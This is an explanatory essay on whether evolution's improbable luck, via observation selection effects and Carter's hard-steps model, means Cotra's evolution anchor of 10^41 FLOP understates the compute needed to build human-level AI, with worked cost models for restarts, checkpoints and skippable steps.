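# Does Evolutionary Improbability Imply a High Compute Cost for Engineered Search?

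## What is the evolution anchor, and why might evolution's luck make it too low?

The evolution anchor is an estimate of how much computation it would take to create an artificial intelligence as capable as a human. It equals the computation that all animal nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans. The figure comes from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on when AI developers would be able to afford the computing power for transformative AI (TAI). Epoch AI, a research group, defines TAI as AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

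In 2020, nobody knew how much computation would be enough. The human brain was the only working example of general intelligence, so Cotra chose six biological quantities, or anchors, as possible guides to the amount. She measured them in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic steps a computer performs. The lowest anchor starts from the computation one human brain does between birth and age 32, about 10^24 FLOP. The evolution anchor is the highest, at about 10^41 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more. The other four, with central estimates between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, extrapolate from how neural networks of that time learned.

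### How Cotra got to 10^41

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to the split between animals and other complex-celled life, roughly 600 million years ago. That is about 10^16 seconds. For the number of animals alive at any moment she took 10^21, the middle of a range of 10^20 to 10^22 for nematodes, a phylum of small worms. She credited each animal with 10^4 FLOP per second, which is her guess for a nematode; the much-studied species *C. elegans* has around 7,500 synapses. Then she multiplied:

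10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second per animal = 10^41 FLOP

Worms can stand in for the ancestors of humans in this estimate because large brains are too few and too recent to change the total much. The nematodes alive today together perform about 10^25 FLOP per second, slightly more than the 7 × 10^24 performed by seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP per second each. For most of evolutionary history there were few humans or none, while tiny animals were probably about as common as they are today. The most compute-intensive training run of 2019, for the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, used about 10^23 FLOP. On Cotra's figures, the animal kingdom performs that much computation in a hundredth of a second.

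The inputs are all rough, and Cotra wrote that she had not investigated them very thoroughly, but other methods give estimates in the same region. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted insects instead of worms and allowed for 10^25 neurons alive at a time. They concluded that a computer would need to run at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second to replay a billion years of evolution in one year. That totals between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, which puts Cotra's figure towards the bottom of their range. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, started from the energy that Earth receives from the Sun and proposed an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP. A figure of 10^45 also circulates, for instance in Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, but Cotra's own number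 is 10^41.

Cotra gave this anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast, but it matters more as an upper limit on the computation required. She put about 90% on the proposition that this much computation, or less, would suffice with the methods of 2020. Ahuja and Schmidt accordingly call the anchor a "soft upper bound". Karnofsky defends the whole framework on similar grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argues that it ignores too much to pick out a year but can indicate by when the absence of transformative AI would be surprising, with evolution's total as the extreme case. Alexander points out that dropping every anchor except a middling one based on the human brain barely changes the forecast. An error of a few orders of magnitude in the evolution anchor therefore has little effect on the average, but it matters much more to the claim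 that the anchor is an upper limit. In Cotra's calculation of dates, transformative AI does not arrive this century if it requires more computation than the evolution anchor.

The argument for treating the evolution anchor as a ceiling is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, using 10^41 FLOP of nervous activity. Designers with that much computation and methods that search about as efficiently as natural selection should be able to produce it too.

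### Evolved observers always see a success

This reasoning assumes that evolution normally needs 10^41 FLOP. But Earth is the only example available, and people can estimate the computation evolution used there only because it produced them.

Shulman and Bostrom had raised the difficulty eight years before Cotra's report, against an older and looser argument that engineers will manage what blind evolution managed. That argument, they noted, needs a premise which usually goes unstated: if evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was not especially hard for evolution. They asked whether the fact of human evolution could tell two scenarios apart. In the one they call Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable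 algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution then needs such extraordinary luck that only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life gets there. (The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms.)

The inhabitants of either universe see the same thing. Every evolved civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors, because the planets where evolution failed have nobody on them to report it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observations can only be made from places that have observers. An evolved observer is certain to find that evolution succeeded on the home planet, whichever scenario is true. By itself, then, the finding is not evidence of how hard that success was, and someone who began at fifty-fifty between the two scenarios should stay there. This conclusion depends on the rules for reasoning from one's own existence, which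 philosophers dispute, and one prominent rule does favour the scenario with more observers in it.

This much luck could be concentrated in a few hard steps. A hard step is a necessary evolutionary step whose expected waiting time is much longer than the planet stays habitable, so it never happens on most planets. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to open five combination locks by guessing at random, and other people hear about it only if all five open in time. The hardest lock has five dials of ten digits each and would take 100 hours on average. Everyone who hears of a success still hears that this lock opened within the hour. Among the successes, it takes about as long to open as a lock that would take ten hours on average, so people can't judge its difficulty from its opening time.

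### Multiplying by the reciprocal of luck

In 2022 the AI researcher Ege Erdil turned this into a direct challenge to the anchor. Call *p* the probability that the computation evolution did on Earth is in fact enough to produce general intelligence. If *p* is small, Earth's history records the price of one lucky run, and an honest bill would include the failed runs on other planets. An event with probability *p* takes 1/*p* independent attempts on average, so the corrected estimate becomes:

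10^41 FLOP × 1/*p*

The factor 1/*p* is a compute multiplier, which scales the evolution anchor up or down to give the compute needed for an engineered search. An engineered search is any process by which designers look for a working system, whether they simulate evolution, train a neural network or do ordinary research. If *p* is one in ten, the multiplier is 10, which makes little difference. If *p* is one in a million, the anchor rises to 10^47 FLOP. If *p* is one in 10^1000, it rises to 10^1041 FLOP, far beyond any computer that anyone could build. Shulman and Bostrom had already made the general point that if intelligence was hard to evolve, producing it reliably by evolutionary methods would require simulating vast numbers of planets.

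The inference is more robust than it may look, because it is consistent with Cotra's arithmetic and relies on her own premise. The evolution anchor assumes that the designers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection. If natural selection typically uses 10^41/*p* FLOP per success, then an equally efficient method should be expected to use the same amount. Because of the observation selection effect, we also can't show that *p* is not tiny by pointing out that evolution succeeded in the one case anyone has observed. Without a lower bound on *p*, the multiplier has no limit, so the anchor could be too low by any factor, which makes it a weak upper bound.

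Replacing 1/*p* with a gentler formula does not fully fix this problem. Suppose the compute required grew only with the number of zeros in 1/*p*. A chance of one in 10^1000 would then multiply the anchor by about 1,000, which is manageable, but the multiplier would still have no upper limit unless *p* had a lower limit above zero. People who take the problem seriously have not agreed on a number. Ahuja and Schmidt collected the published criticisms of the anchor and recorded adjustments for this one ranging from none to six orders of magnitude.

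### Evolution's odds and a designer's costs

The weak point of the inference is its use of *p*, the per-planet probability, which is the chance that a step, or the whole sequence, happens on one Earth-like planet while it is habitable. This probability describes natural selection under Earth's conditions, so it depends on how many organisms the planet can feed, how often their DNA is miscopied, how the climate changes, and how long the oceans last. The compute an engineered search needs depends instead on what the designers try, in what order, and what they know when they start.

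Hanson's example of a five-dial lock shows how much search time depends on the method. The lock has 100,000 combinations, and his figures imply 3.6 seconds per guess, so someone guessing at random for an hour makes 1,000 guesses and has about a 1% chance of opening it. Dividing the hour by that chance gives 100 hours, which is the right estimate for the next person who guesses at random. The random guesser's chance remains 1% even if other people can open the same lock much faster. Someone who knows the code needs 3.6 seconds, and someone who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 50 guesses, or three minutes.

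The compute a search needs is the number of candidates it generates and tests, multiplied by the compute used on each. The per-planet probability determines neither number for a designer. Shulman and Bostrom list ways engineers could improve on natural selection even if they copied its general method. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, whereas much of natural selection acts on contests between immune systems and parasites. They could also stop producing mutations that have always been lethal, and replace the environment's haphazard challenges with a graded series of tests. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, since ecology set their size, and that survival in the wild is a noisy measure of ability. A designer can also save a partial success and restart from it, whereas evolution on a new planet has to start from the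 beginning.

All of this might push the multiplier below one, but it might not be enough if evolution was extremely lucky. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and found no good basis for choosing among those figures. Even the largest saving, a factor of 10^25, is far smaller than 10^1000.

A small *p* implies a large compute cost only if a designer would face similarly poor odds at whatever step was improbable for evolution. The Hard Intelligence scenario makes this premise easy to overlook because it combines the claim that very few planets with life produce human-level intelligence with a separate claim that workable algorithms for intelligence are rare and hard to reach by small improvements. Only the second claim implies that designers would have difficulty too. Human-level intelligence might arise on only one in 10^1000 planets with life because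 life almost never gets beyond single cells, which would not be an obstacle for engineers using computers. It might also be that rare because brains that can scale up to human level are nearly impossible to find by any method, in which case 10^41 FLOP could be far too low. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that lucky geology or a lack of meteor impacts would correspond to a serious problem for AI designers. They were less sure about the first neurons, because computer models of single neurons predict much of what real ones do but may still lack something subtle that evolution was very lucky to find.

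## How does a small chance per planet translate into a cost of search?

Even if designers had to repeat every step that was improbable for evolution, at the same odds, the compute multiplier would depend on how much of a failed attempt the search can keep, so it would not have to be 1/*p*. The standard model of hard steps is simple enough to show how much this matters.

### The chance of finishing in time

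In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the astrophysicist Carter (1983) supposed that intelligent life requires *n* hard steps, each with a fixed chance of happening per unit of time. In the version of the model used below, the steps also come in a fixed order. Once one step has happened on a planet, the next happens at a constant rate *r*, however much time has already passed, so the average wait between them is 1/*r*.

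A step that occurs at rate *r* is hard when *rT* is much smaller than one, where *T* is the planet's habitable lifetime. If *rT* is 0.01, the average wait is 100 habitable lifetimes, and the step would have about a 1% chance of occurring on a planet if the whole habitable lifetime were available for it.

To finish the sequence, a planet needs every step to fall within its lifetime, which contributes a factor of *rT* for each. The steps must also fall in the right order. Rare events of this kind are about equally likely to happen at any moment in the window, and *n* random dates come out in one particular order once in *n*! times (*n*! is *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1). So the per-planet probability is roughly:

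*p* ≈ (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ) × *T*^*n* / *n*!

Carter's own formula has no *n*! because he let the steps happen in any order to keep the algebra simple. He noted that the chance still grows as the same power of *T* when the order is fixed and the rates differ. With three hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has eight times the chance of completing them.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that the same mathematics has described cancer since 1953. A human cancer typically needs six or seven mutations in a single cell, and each would take far longer than a lifetime to occur in any given cell. About 40% of people develop cancer anyway, because the body has about 3 × 10^13 cells. The risk rises in proportion to the number of cells, but much faster with time. For a cancer that needs six mutations,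 doubling the time multiplies each cell's risk by about 64.

Evolution would have longer to run on planets around red dwarfs, small stars that burn for about a trillion years. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues calculated that if such planets were otherwise as suitable as Earth, they would be between 10^4 and 10^10 times as likely to complete the sequence, depending on the number of steps (*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, 2021). Since humans do not live around a red dwarf, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something else makes those planets over 10,000 times less suitable.

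### Six million histories or three hundred

If there are three hard steps, each with *rT* = 0.01, the formula gives *p* ≈ 0.01³/6, or about 1.7 × 10^-7. We can measure the compute a search needs in histories, where one history is a simulation of Earth for one habitable lifetime.

A designer who runs a history to its end, deletes it and starts another will need 1/*p* histories on average, or about 6 million, which is the multiplier in Erdil's challenge.

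If a designer lets a single history run past its natural end, each step takes 100 lifetimes on average. The three steps together take 300 histories' worth of computation, 20,000 times less.

Using checkpoints gives the same total. The designer saves the state of the simulated planet as soon as a step happens and starts every later attempt from there. Each step then takes about 100 attempts of one lifetime each, so three steps again take about 300 lifetimes of simulation. The attempts from one checkpoint can run side by side on many computers, which shortens the calendar time but leaves the amount of computation about the same.

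Of the 6 million planets, about 60,000 take the first step in time, some 300 of those also take the second, and one takes the third. The search has therefore solved the first step 60,000 times and discarded every solution but one. A search that keeps its first solution needs to solve that step only once before working on the next, so its total wait is the sum 1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + 1/*r*₃. When each failure sends the search back to the start, the total number of attempts is instead the product of the numbers needed for each step.

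More frequent restarts make this worse. If the designer stopped each of the three-step histories halfway, each would cost half as much and succeed an eighth as often, so the total bill would quadruple. The gap also widens quickly with the number of steps:

| Hard steps, each with *rT* = 0.01 | Rerunning whole planets (histories) | One longer run, or checkpoints (histories) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
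| 2 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 6 million | 300 |
| 6 | 7 × 10^14 | 600 |
| 10 | 4 × 10^26 | 1,000 |

If a search has only one step, there is no earlier progress to lose, so restarting the search takes the same compute as retrying the step. If all the improbability on Earth lay in one event, and designers had to repeat that event with the same odds and compute per attempt as in nature, the compute multiplier would be 1/*p*.

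### How Erdil reduced his own correction

In a reply to Erdil's 2022 question, a commenter whom Ahuja and Schmidt name as John Schulman thought that picking one winner out of *N* independent computations is much less useful than running one computation *N* times as long. On this view, selection only helps with guessing what can't be worked out another way. If Earth was in effect selected from *N* worlds because observers arose here, that luck should then multiply the computation required by much less than *N*.

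In the hard-steps model, if there are at least two hard steps, running one planet for *N* times as long raises the chance of success more than running *N* separate planets. While the chances are small, the longer run raises them by a factor of *N*^*n*, where *n* is the number of hard steps, and the separate planets raise them by a factor of *N*.

Erdil then quantified this using Hanson's model of "grabby" aliens, civilisations that spread fast and visibly change the space they occupy. If such civilisations arise about a billion light years apart, there is roughly one for every 10^20 planets, so a planet's chance of producing one in about 10 billion years would be 10^-20. If there were ten hard steps, a run 100 times longer would multiply that chance by 100^10, or 10^20, bringing it to roughly even odds. Correcting for the small chance would therefore multiply the computation by only 100.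 With *n* hard steps, the correction is about 20/*n* orders of magnitude, which is 20 for one step, 10 for two and 2 for ten. Carter's paper contains almost the same calculation, a rough estimate that ten steps with an average completion time 100 times the habitable window would give a chance of around 10^-20.

Erdil took ten as Hanson's best guess for the number of steps, but Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible. Six steps would make the correction 3.3 orders of magnitude, and the plausible range would put it between 1.7 and 6.7. The top of that range is close to the ceiling of six orders of magnitude that Ahuja and Schmidt recorded for this criticism.

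The rule works only if the steps are about equally hard. For a given *p* and number of steps, the total wait is shortest when they are equally hard, so 20/*n* is close to the smallest correction possible, and two orders of magnitude for ten steps is optimistic. With two equally hard steps and a per-planet chance of 10^-20, a longer run takes about 10^10 histories. If one step instead has *rT* = 0.01 and the other 2 × 10^-18, the per-planet chance is the same, but the run takes 5 × 10^17 histories. Fossil dates can't show how evenly the difficulty was divided among the steps, just as opening times can't show this for Hanson's locks.

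The figure of 10^-20 is also uncertain. It provides the lower bound on *p* that Erdil's challenge lacked, but only if one accepts Hanson's spacing of alien civilisations. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead barely constrained the rates, allowing an average wait of up to 10^10 billion years per step. In a four-step version of their model, the per-planet chance had an 89% probability of being below 10^-24. Even if all four steps had the longest wait they allowed, which would make *p* about 3 × 10^-39, one longer run would take as much compute as about 8 × 10^9 histories, far fewer than 1/*p*. They admit that their limit on the wait is arbitrary, and a higher limit would increase the compute needed in proportion.

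### When the product comes back

A longer run takes little compute only if completed steps are permanent. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) drop this assumption by modeling catastrophes that undo earlier steps. In the histories that succeed, the vulnerable steps happen in quick succession because a planet must complete them all between catastrophes.

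Such histories are rare, and the cost rises accordingly. If catastrophes arrive at rate *m* and send the planet back to the start, the average wait for *n* equally hard steps is:

((1 + *m*/*r*)^*n* − 1) / *m*

In the three-step example, one catastrophe per habitable lifetime raises the compute needed for a longer run from 300 histories to about a million. Five per lifetime raise it to 25 million. With only one catastrophe in every 100 lifetimes, a longer run needs 700 histories, so it keeps most of its advantage when catastrophes are as rare as the steps themselves. Checkpointing still needs 300 histories in all these cases, because the designer reloads the saved planet and continues from there.

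Checkpoints also help with what Hanson and colleagues call "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately and allow no second attempt, so extra time doesn't help. If one with a 1% chance of success is added to the end of the three-step sequence, rerunning whole planets takes 600 million histories. A designer who lets each history run until it reaches the final step needs about 100 such runs, or 30,000 histories. With a checkpoint just before the final step, the designer needs the original 300 histories plus about 100 tries at that step alone.

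Within one planet, heredity can preserve some partial progress, as a checkpoint does in a computer search. Cleynen, Fox and Shirokikh (2026), in *Pathways of early evolution from the perspectives of a riboreplisome*, modelled the origin of the cell's protein-making machinery as twelve steps. They gave the first a chance of 10^-10 per generation, the second 10^-7, and the other ten 10^-2 each. If a single self-copying RNA molecule carries all the functions and passes on each gain, the expected waits add up to about 10^10 generations, nearly all of them for the first step. If separate molecules must acquire all twelve functions at once, and lose any partial set, the chances multiply to 10^-37 per generation. (The paper also gives 10^-60 in one place, which does not match its step values.) In simulations of this second case covering 5 × 10^13 generations, the twelve functions never appeared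 together. The probabilities and the rule for losing progress are assumptions, so the result is better evidence about the arithmetic than about early chemistry.

Constant rates are another simplification, because oxygen levels, the amount of living matter and the frequency of asteroid impacts have all changed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues kept the rates fixed mainly because that required the fewest biological assumptions. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) instead lets the chances of moving between four stages of life vary with the planet's age.

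How changing rates affect a designer's search depends on whether they rise or fall. If an opportunity closes, running the search for longer doesn't help, but the designer can retry any number of times from a state saved just before it opened. If conditions improve with time, the designer can avoid repeating the wait by starting from a state saved after the improvement. Restarting too early can be wasteful, however. Hanson and colleagues describe a step that needs a species with the right combination of body parts, where the range of available parts grows as evolution goes on. If the step needs two parts, ten fresh attempts raise the chance tenfold, while one attempt ten times as long raises it a hundredfold.

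Checkpointing, unlike a longer run, also requires the designer to recognise a success in order to save it. Suppose a system needs three components, each built on the one before, and one candidate in 100 works at each stage. If a test identifies each working component, the search takes about 300 trials. If the only test is whether the finished system works, the designer doesn't know which first component to build on, so has to guess all three correctly in the same attempt. That takes 100 × 100 × 100 trials, or a million. The stages multiply again, even though no progress has been lost to a catastrophe or a deadline.

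Partial tests lead to an intermediate number of trials. If the designer can check the first two components only as a pair, finding the pair takes 10,000 trials and finding the third component takes another 100. Tests can also help when they are imperfect. Suppose each intermediate test passes every working component and 1% of the failures. The designer would then carry about two candidates into the second stage and three into the third, and the search would take roughly 600 trials instead of 300.

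Protein folding shows how large this effect can be. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that a chain of 300 amino acids could take more than 10^285 shapes. An ocean of these molecules, each trying a trillion shapes a second at random, would take far longer than the age of the universe to find a particular one. Most real proteins fold within seconds because the forces within the chain favour partial folds that lead towards the final shape. But evolution selected sequences that fold this reliably, and there may have been no comparable guidance before life began.

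### The cost formula

All of these cases fit one formula. Divide the search into stages, each of which ends in a success that the search can recognise and keep. Then:

total cost = (*k*₁ × *c*₁) + (*k*₂ × *c*₂) + … + (*k*ₙ × *c*ₙ)

Here *k* is the expected number of trials at a stage, and *c* is the computation for one trial, including the test. If each trial has the same independent chance of success, *k* is one divided by that chance. If several steps give no recognisable sign of success until the last, they count as a single stage, and its *k* is the product of the expected number of trials for each step. Dividing the total computation by 10^41 FLOP gives the compute multiplier.

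The number of trials in an engineered search can differ from the number in nature, even at stages that were easy for natural selection. Carter estimated that evolution took tens of thousands of times longer than it would have if strong selection had steadily favoured the present outcome.

The computation needed for each trial varies even more. The evolution anchor counts only nervous activity, so it assigns no computation to the billion years a planet might take to evolve its first neuron. A simulation would also have to include the animals' surroundings. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates for simulating a billion years of these surroundings, ranging from about 5 × 10^27 FLOP for a world as detailed as *Minecraft* to 10^60 FLOP for one that tracks every atom. The lowest estimate would add almost nothing to the anchor, while the highest would exceed it by 19 orders of magnitude.

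The least likely step need not use the most compute, because a trial at one stage can need far more compute than a trial at another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stage takes a million trials at 10^20 FLOP each, the next takes 100 trials at 10^35, and the last takes three at 10^40. The stages use 10^26, 10^37 and 3 × 10^40 FLOP. The million-to-one step is a negligible part of the total, and the multiplier is 0.3. If the designer could recognise only the finished result, the same search would need 3 × 10^8 full attempts and about 3 × 10^48 FLOP, a multiplier of 30 million. A stage that designers can skip adds no compute, however few planets got past it.

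## Which lucky steps would a designer of AI have to repeat?

A lucky step in evolution increases the compute needed to develop AI only if it produced something that designers still have to find. Most of the steps that biologists suspect were improbable produced chemistry or cell structure, which a software project does not need.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) collects the tests that researchers have added to Carter's definition of a hard step. Each hard step should have happened only once on Earth, and the steps should be spaced roughly evenly in time. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) lists six events that might qualify: the origin of life, the bacteria that make oxygen by photosynthesis, complex cells, sex, large animals and humans. For AI, neurons belong on the list too.

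| Step | Earliest evidence (years ago) | Known origins | Can a computer-based project skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4.1 to 3.5 billion | One | Yes |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | About 3.5 billion, not quite certain | One | Yes |
| Complex cells (eukaryotes) | 1.9 to 1.6 billion | One | Yes |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.2 billion | Probably one | Yes |
| Multicellular animals | About 600 million | One for animals, over 40 for multicellular life | Yes |
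| Neurons | About 600 million | Probably one | Only if artificial neurons are an adequate substitute |
| Human-level cognition | 200,000 to 80,000 | One | No, this is the goal |

The origin of life gave Earth molecules that copy themselves. How it happened is still unclear, partly because nobody knows how life acquired error correction without already having some. Computers already copy files and correct errors, so AI designers do not have to solve this problem.

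Photosynthesis and complex cells both changed how life gets its energy. Shulman and Bostrom leave such steps out because computers run on electrical power, so a designer can build an intelligent machine without reinventing the molecules that supply a cell's energy. They add that molecular evolution may have accounted for a large part of all the selection that has taken place on Earth.

The evolution of complex cells could have been extremely improbable without being a problem for engineers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe two obstacles. A simple cell had to take in a bacterium, although only complex cells have the machinery for swallowing other cells. It then had to survive, without a nucleus to protect its genes, while stretches of the bacterium's DNA disrupted them. Overcoming each obstacle may have required a very rare accident, but neither obstacle has a counterpart in software.

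Sex speeds up evolution in large populations by mixing genes from different parents, and a designer who wants that effect can program it. Designers already have computers, as Shulman observes in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, so they would not have to repeat the evolution of multicellular bodies. He gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for modern people.

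Multiplying the evolution anchor by the odds against complex cells would therefore charge designers for luck they don't need.

A single known origin is weak evidence that a step was hard, because whatever arises first may occupy the available niche and keep rivals from developing. Shulman and Bostrom suspect this happened with human-level intelligence, since humans caused the extinction of all the other hominids. Repeated origins are much stronger evidence that a step was not hard, because observers could exist even if each required step had happened only once. The 40 or more origins of multicellular life therefore show that it is not astronomically rare, and the separate evolution of complex cognition in octopuses and crows counts against a hard step between simple nervous systems and complex brains.

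### What the dates can show

For steps that happened only once, the main remaining evidence is when they happened. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) uses an example of five locks, with one to five dials, to show how little we can infer about a step's difficulty from its date. The right-hand column gives the average times in the rare attempts that open all five locks within the hour.

| Lock | Average time with no deadline (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour (hours) |
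|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

The easy locks take about their usual time, but even a lock that needed a million years on average would look no different from the two hardest.

This happens because a lock that takes 100 hours on average is almost as likely to open in the first minute of the hour as in the last. Making the lock harder to open makes successes rarer but not later. In successful runs, the dates of *n* hard steps therefore behave like *n* points dropped at random on a line, which divide it into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length. If the line is the planet's habitable lifetime *T*, the average wait for each hard step and the average time left at the end are both *T*/(*n* + 1).

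The time left on Earth therefore limits the likely number of hard steps. Suppose humans appeared 4.4 billion years into a habitable period of 5.5 billion, leaving 1.1 billion before the brightening Sun makes the planet too hot. If all *n* hard steps happen within that period, the chance that they all fall in its first 80% is 0.8^*n*. For seven steps this is 21%, the figure Hanson calculated. Shulman and Bostrom conclude there were probably fewer than eight.

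The number of steps could be higher than eight. Ten steps would still leave this much time in 11% of successful histories, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an analysis in which up to 12 steps fall within the 95% confidence interval. Hanson and colleagues compared the expected gap with the 1.1 billion years remaining, which suggests about four steps, and with the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear, which suggests 12 or 13. Their middle estimate is six.

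The limit also depends on how long Earth would have stayed habitable. Carter estimated one or two hard steps when he thought several billion years remained, and raised this to between four and eight after climate models cut the remainder to about one billion. If an unrelated disaster would have ended complex life within 300 million years, even 24 steps would fit the dates as well as seven do now. Hanson points out in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that the dates fit fewer hard steps if part of the time was spent waiting for suitable conditions. Mills and colleagues propose that changing environments set all the timing and that no step was hard.

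Even a loose limit on the number of hard steps rules out one reason AI might need a great deal of compute, which is that human intelligence required hundreds of improbable improvements to the brain, one after another. A hundred hard steps would come about 54 million years apart on average, and the chance of having 1.1 billion years left over would be about one in five billion. Shulman and Bostrom therefore reject the idea that luck steadily accelerated the evolution of intelligence over billions of years. Apart from a few hard steps, ordinary selection must have been enough to produce the progress in the fossil record.

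The same reasoning limits how many hard steps can be recent. Suppose there were seven, and the last was the arrival of humans. The other six are then equally likely to fall anywhere in the preceding 4.4 billion years. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about 6 million years ago, and the chance that at least one of the six came after that is about 0.8%. So there has probably been at most one hard step since the split. Hanson drew the same conclusion about the last 100 million years, but the chance of a second step in that period is about 13%, so the claim is weaker.

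### How improbable were the steps together?

Carter and Hanson assumed that the steps were hard and asked how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the number of steps and used the dates to infer the average wait for each.

Their fullest model has four steps, with life appearing 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, sex 1.2 billion years ago and human intelligence roughly now. It assumes a habitable period that began 4.2 billion years ago and lasts 5.2 billion years. Nobody knows even to the nearest factor of ten how long each step typically takes, so they started by giving every tenfold range of waiting times equal probability. The range ran from a few minutes, about the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide, to 10^10 billion years. They then calculated how probable the actual dates are under each combination of typical waiting times, given that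 all four steps happen while the planet is habitable.

The dates are good evidence against short average waits. If complex cells took 100 million years to evolve on average, the chance of their taking at least a billion would be about one in 22,000, and on Earth they took about two billion. But once the average wait is much longer than the planet's lifetime, making it longer still does not change the expected dates on the planets that succeed, so an average wait of a trillion years fits the record about as well as one of a billion billion.

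Taking account of the dates lowers, from 18% to 0.03%, the model's probability that more than one in 100 Earth-like planets completes all four steps.

The assumed maximum wait mostly determines how far below one in 100 the chance lies, but it has less effect on the conclusion that intelligent life is rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have to rule out average waits above about 16 billion years per step, roughly three times Earth's habitable lifetime, to get even a 10% probability that more than one planet in ten produces intelligent life. Evidence that a step happened twice independently, or almost as soon as conditions allowed, such as life within 5 million years, would show that the step was not extremely rare. Dating the first complex cells to 3 billion years ago would not be enough. The conclusion could also reverse under the self-indication assumption, the disputed rule that favours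 worlds with more observers.

These results cover all four steps in the sequence, but a designer can skip every step except human intelligence. If every step has the maximum wait, human intelligence contributes a factor of only about 5 × 10^-10 to the per-planet chance of 3 × 10^-39. Basing a compute multiplier on the full figure would therefore overstate the compute needed to repeat that step by 29 orders of magnitude.

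Skipping steps saves much less time for a search that keeps its progress. At these rates, its total wait falls only from about 8 billion planetary lifetimes to 2 billion. The saving is large only if the early steps were much harder than the one that remains, and we can't tell from the dates whether they were. Under the model, the average wait for intelligence could be anywhere from a few billion years to 10^10 billion years, with each factor of ten about equally likely over most of that range.

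### Was there a hard step from apes to humans?

Human-level cognition is the only step in the table that designers certainly can't skip, so it matters a great deal whether the one recent hard step that the dates permit occurred. Erdil argued that it probably didn't. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, the post that raised his challenge, he observed that hard steps should take about as long as the time Earth has left, many hundreds of millions of years, and that apes became humans far too quickly for that. He later added that if this transition had been especially hard, there would have to be on the order of 100 hard steps in total, which would conflict with the time Earth has left and with the slow pace of earlier changes, such as the move from single cells to multicellular life.

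This argument assumes that the wait for human-level cognition began with apes. If only an ape could take the step, and it was one of seven hard steps, the chance of completing it within 6 million years would be less than 1%. But if many kinds of animal could have taken it, the wait began much earlier, and an ape happened to be the animal that took it. Carter's list starts the wait at the first large animals, about 600 million years before human civilisation, which he counts as the sixth hard step. The other gaps between his steps range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years.

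Relative brain size has risen fairly steadily in both mammals and birds since the mass extinction 65 million years ago. Hanson therefore reasoned that if large brains were the last hard step, the lucky change should have come before the two lineages separated, at least about 300 million years ago. Alternatively, mammals may have gained a potential for language that birds lacked, but been unable to use it until their brains were large enough. He also suggested that the last step might have required large brains and good hands to appear in the same animal.

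Erdil's argument is therefore good evidence against a hard step that only apes could take, but not against one that was open to many animals for hundreds of millions of years. Shulman lists a hard step from monkeys, crows or octopuses to humans as one of the major remaining possibilities.

Most of the difficulty could also lie in a single step. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post, imagines a brain with two parts. Ordinary selection can improve one part, but the other is extremely hard to find, so for a long time a crude substitute does its job in a narrow range of situations. Then the hard part appears by luck and replaces the substitute, and ordinary selection resumes. The fossil record would contain one quick transition, which is consistent with the dates, but designers might have to find a component that evolution almost never finds. The post describes a possible mechanism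 and does not show that human brains contain such a part.

Erdil accepted that evolution probably got very lucky at some step, because otherwise it would be hard to explain why we see no alien civilisations, unless the main obstacle still lies ahead of humanity. But he conceded that all of the luck might have been in an early step such as the origin of life, and AI research already has the equivalent of that step. In that case, the evolution anchor would need no correction for luck, even if Earth were one of very few planets with intelligent life.

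### Could luck in neurons or genomes still matter?

Erdil's concession removes the problem only if the early steps left nothing else for designers to find. Neurons may be an exception, because AI designers use something modelled on them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some early nervous systems may have been much better suited than others to growing into human-level brains. If the first kind to arise on a planet takes over, evolution there has only one chance to produce a good one.

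This sort of luck would not show in the dates at which each stage evolved. Suppose neurons evolve quickly on every planet with animals, but only one planet in a million gets a kind that can scale up to human level. Human-level intelligence would then be a million times rarer, but on the planets where it evolved, each stage would take its normal time. The limits on the number of hard steps do not apply to this kind of luck, because they cover only steps that evolution can keep attempting.

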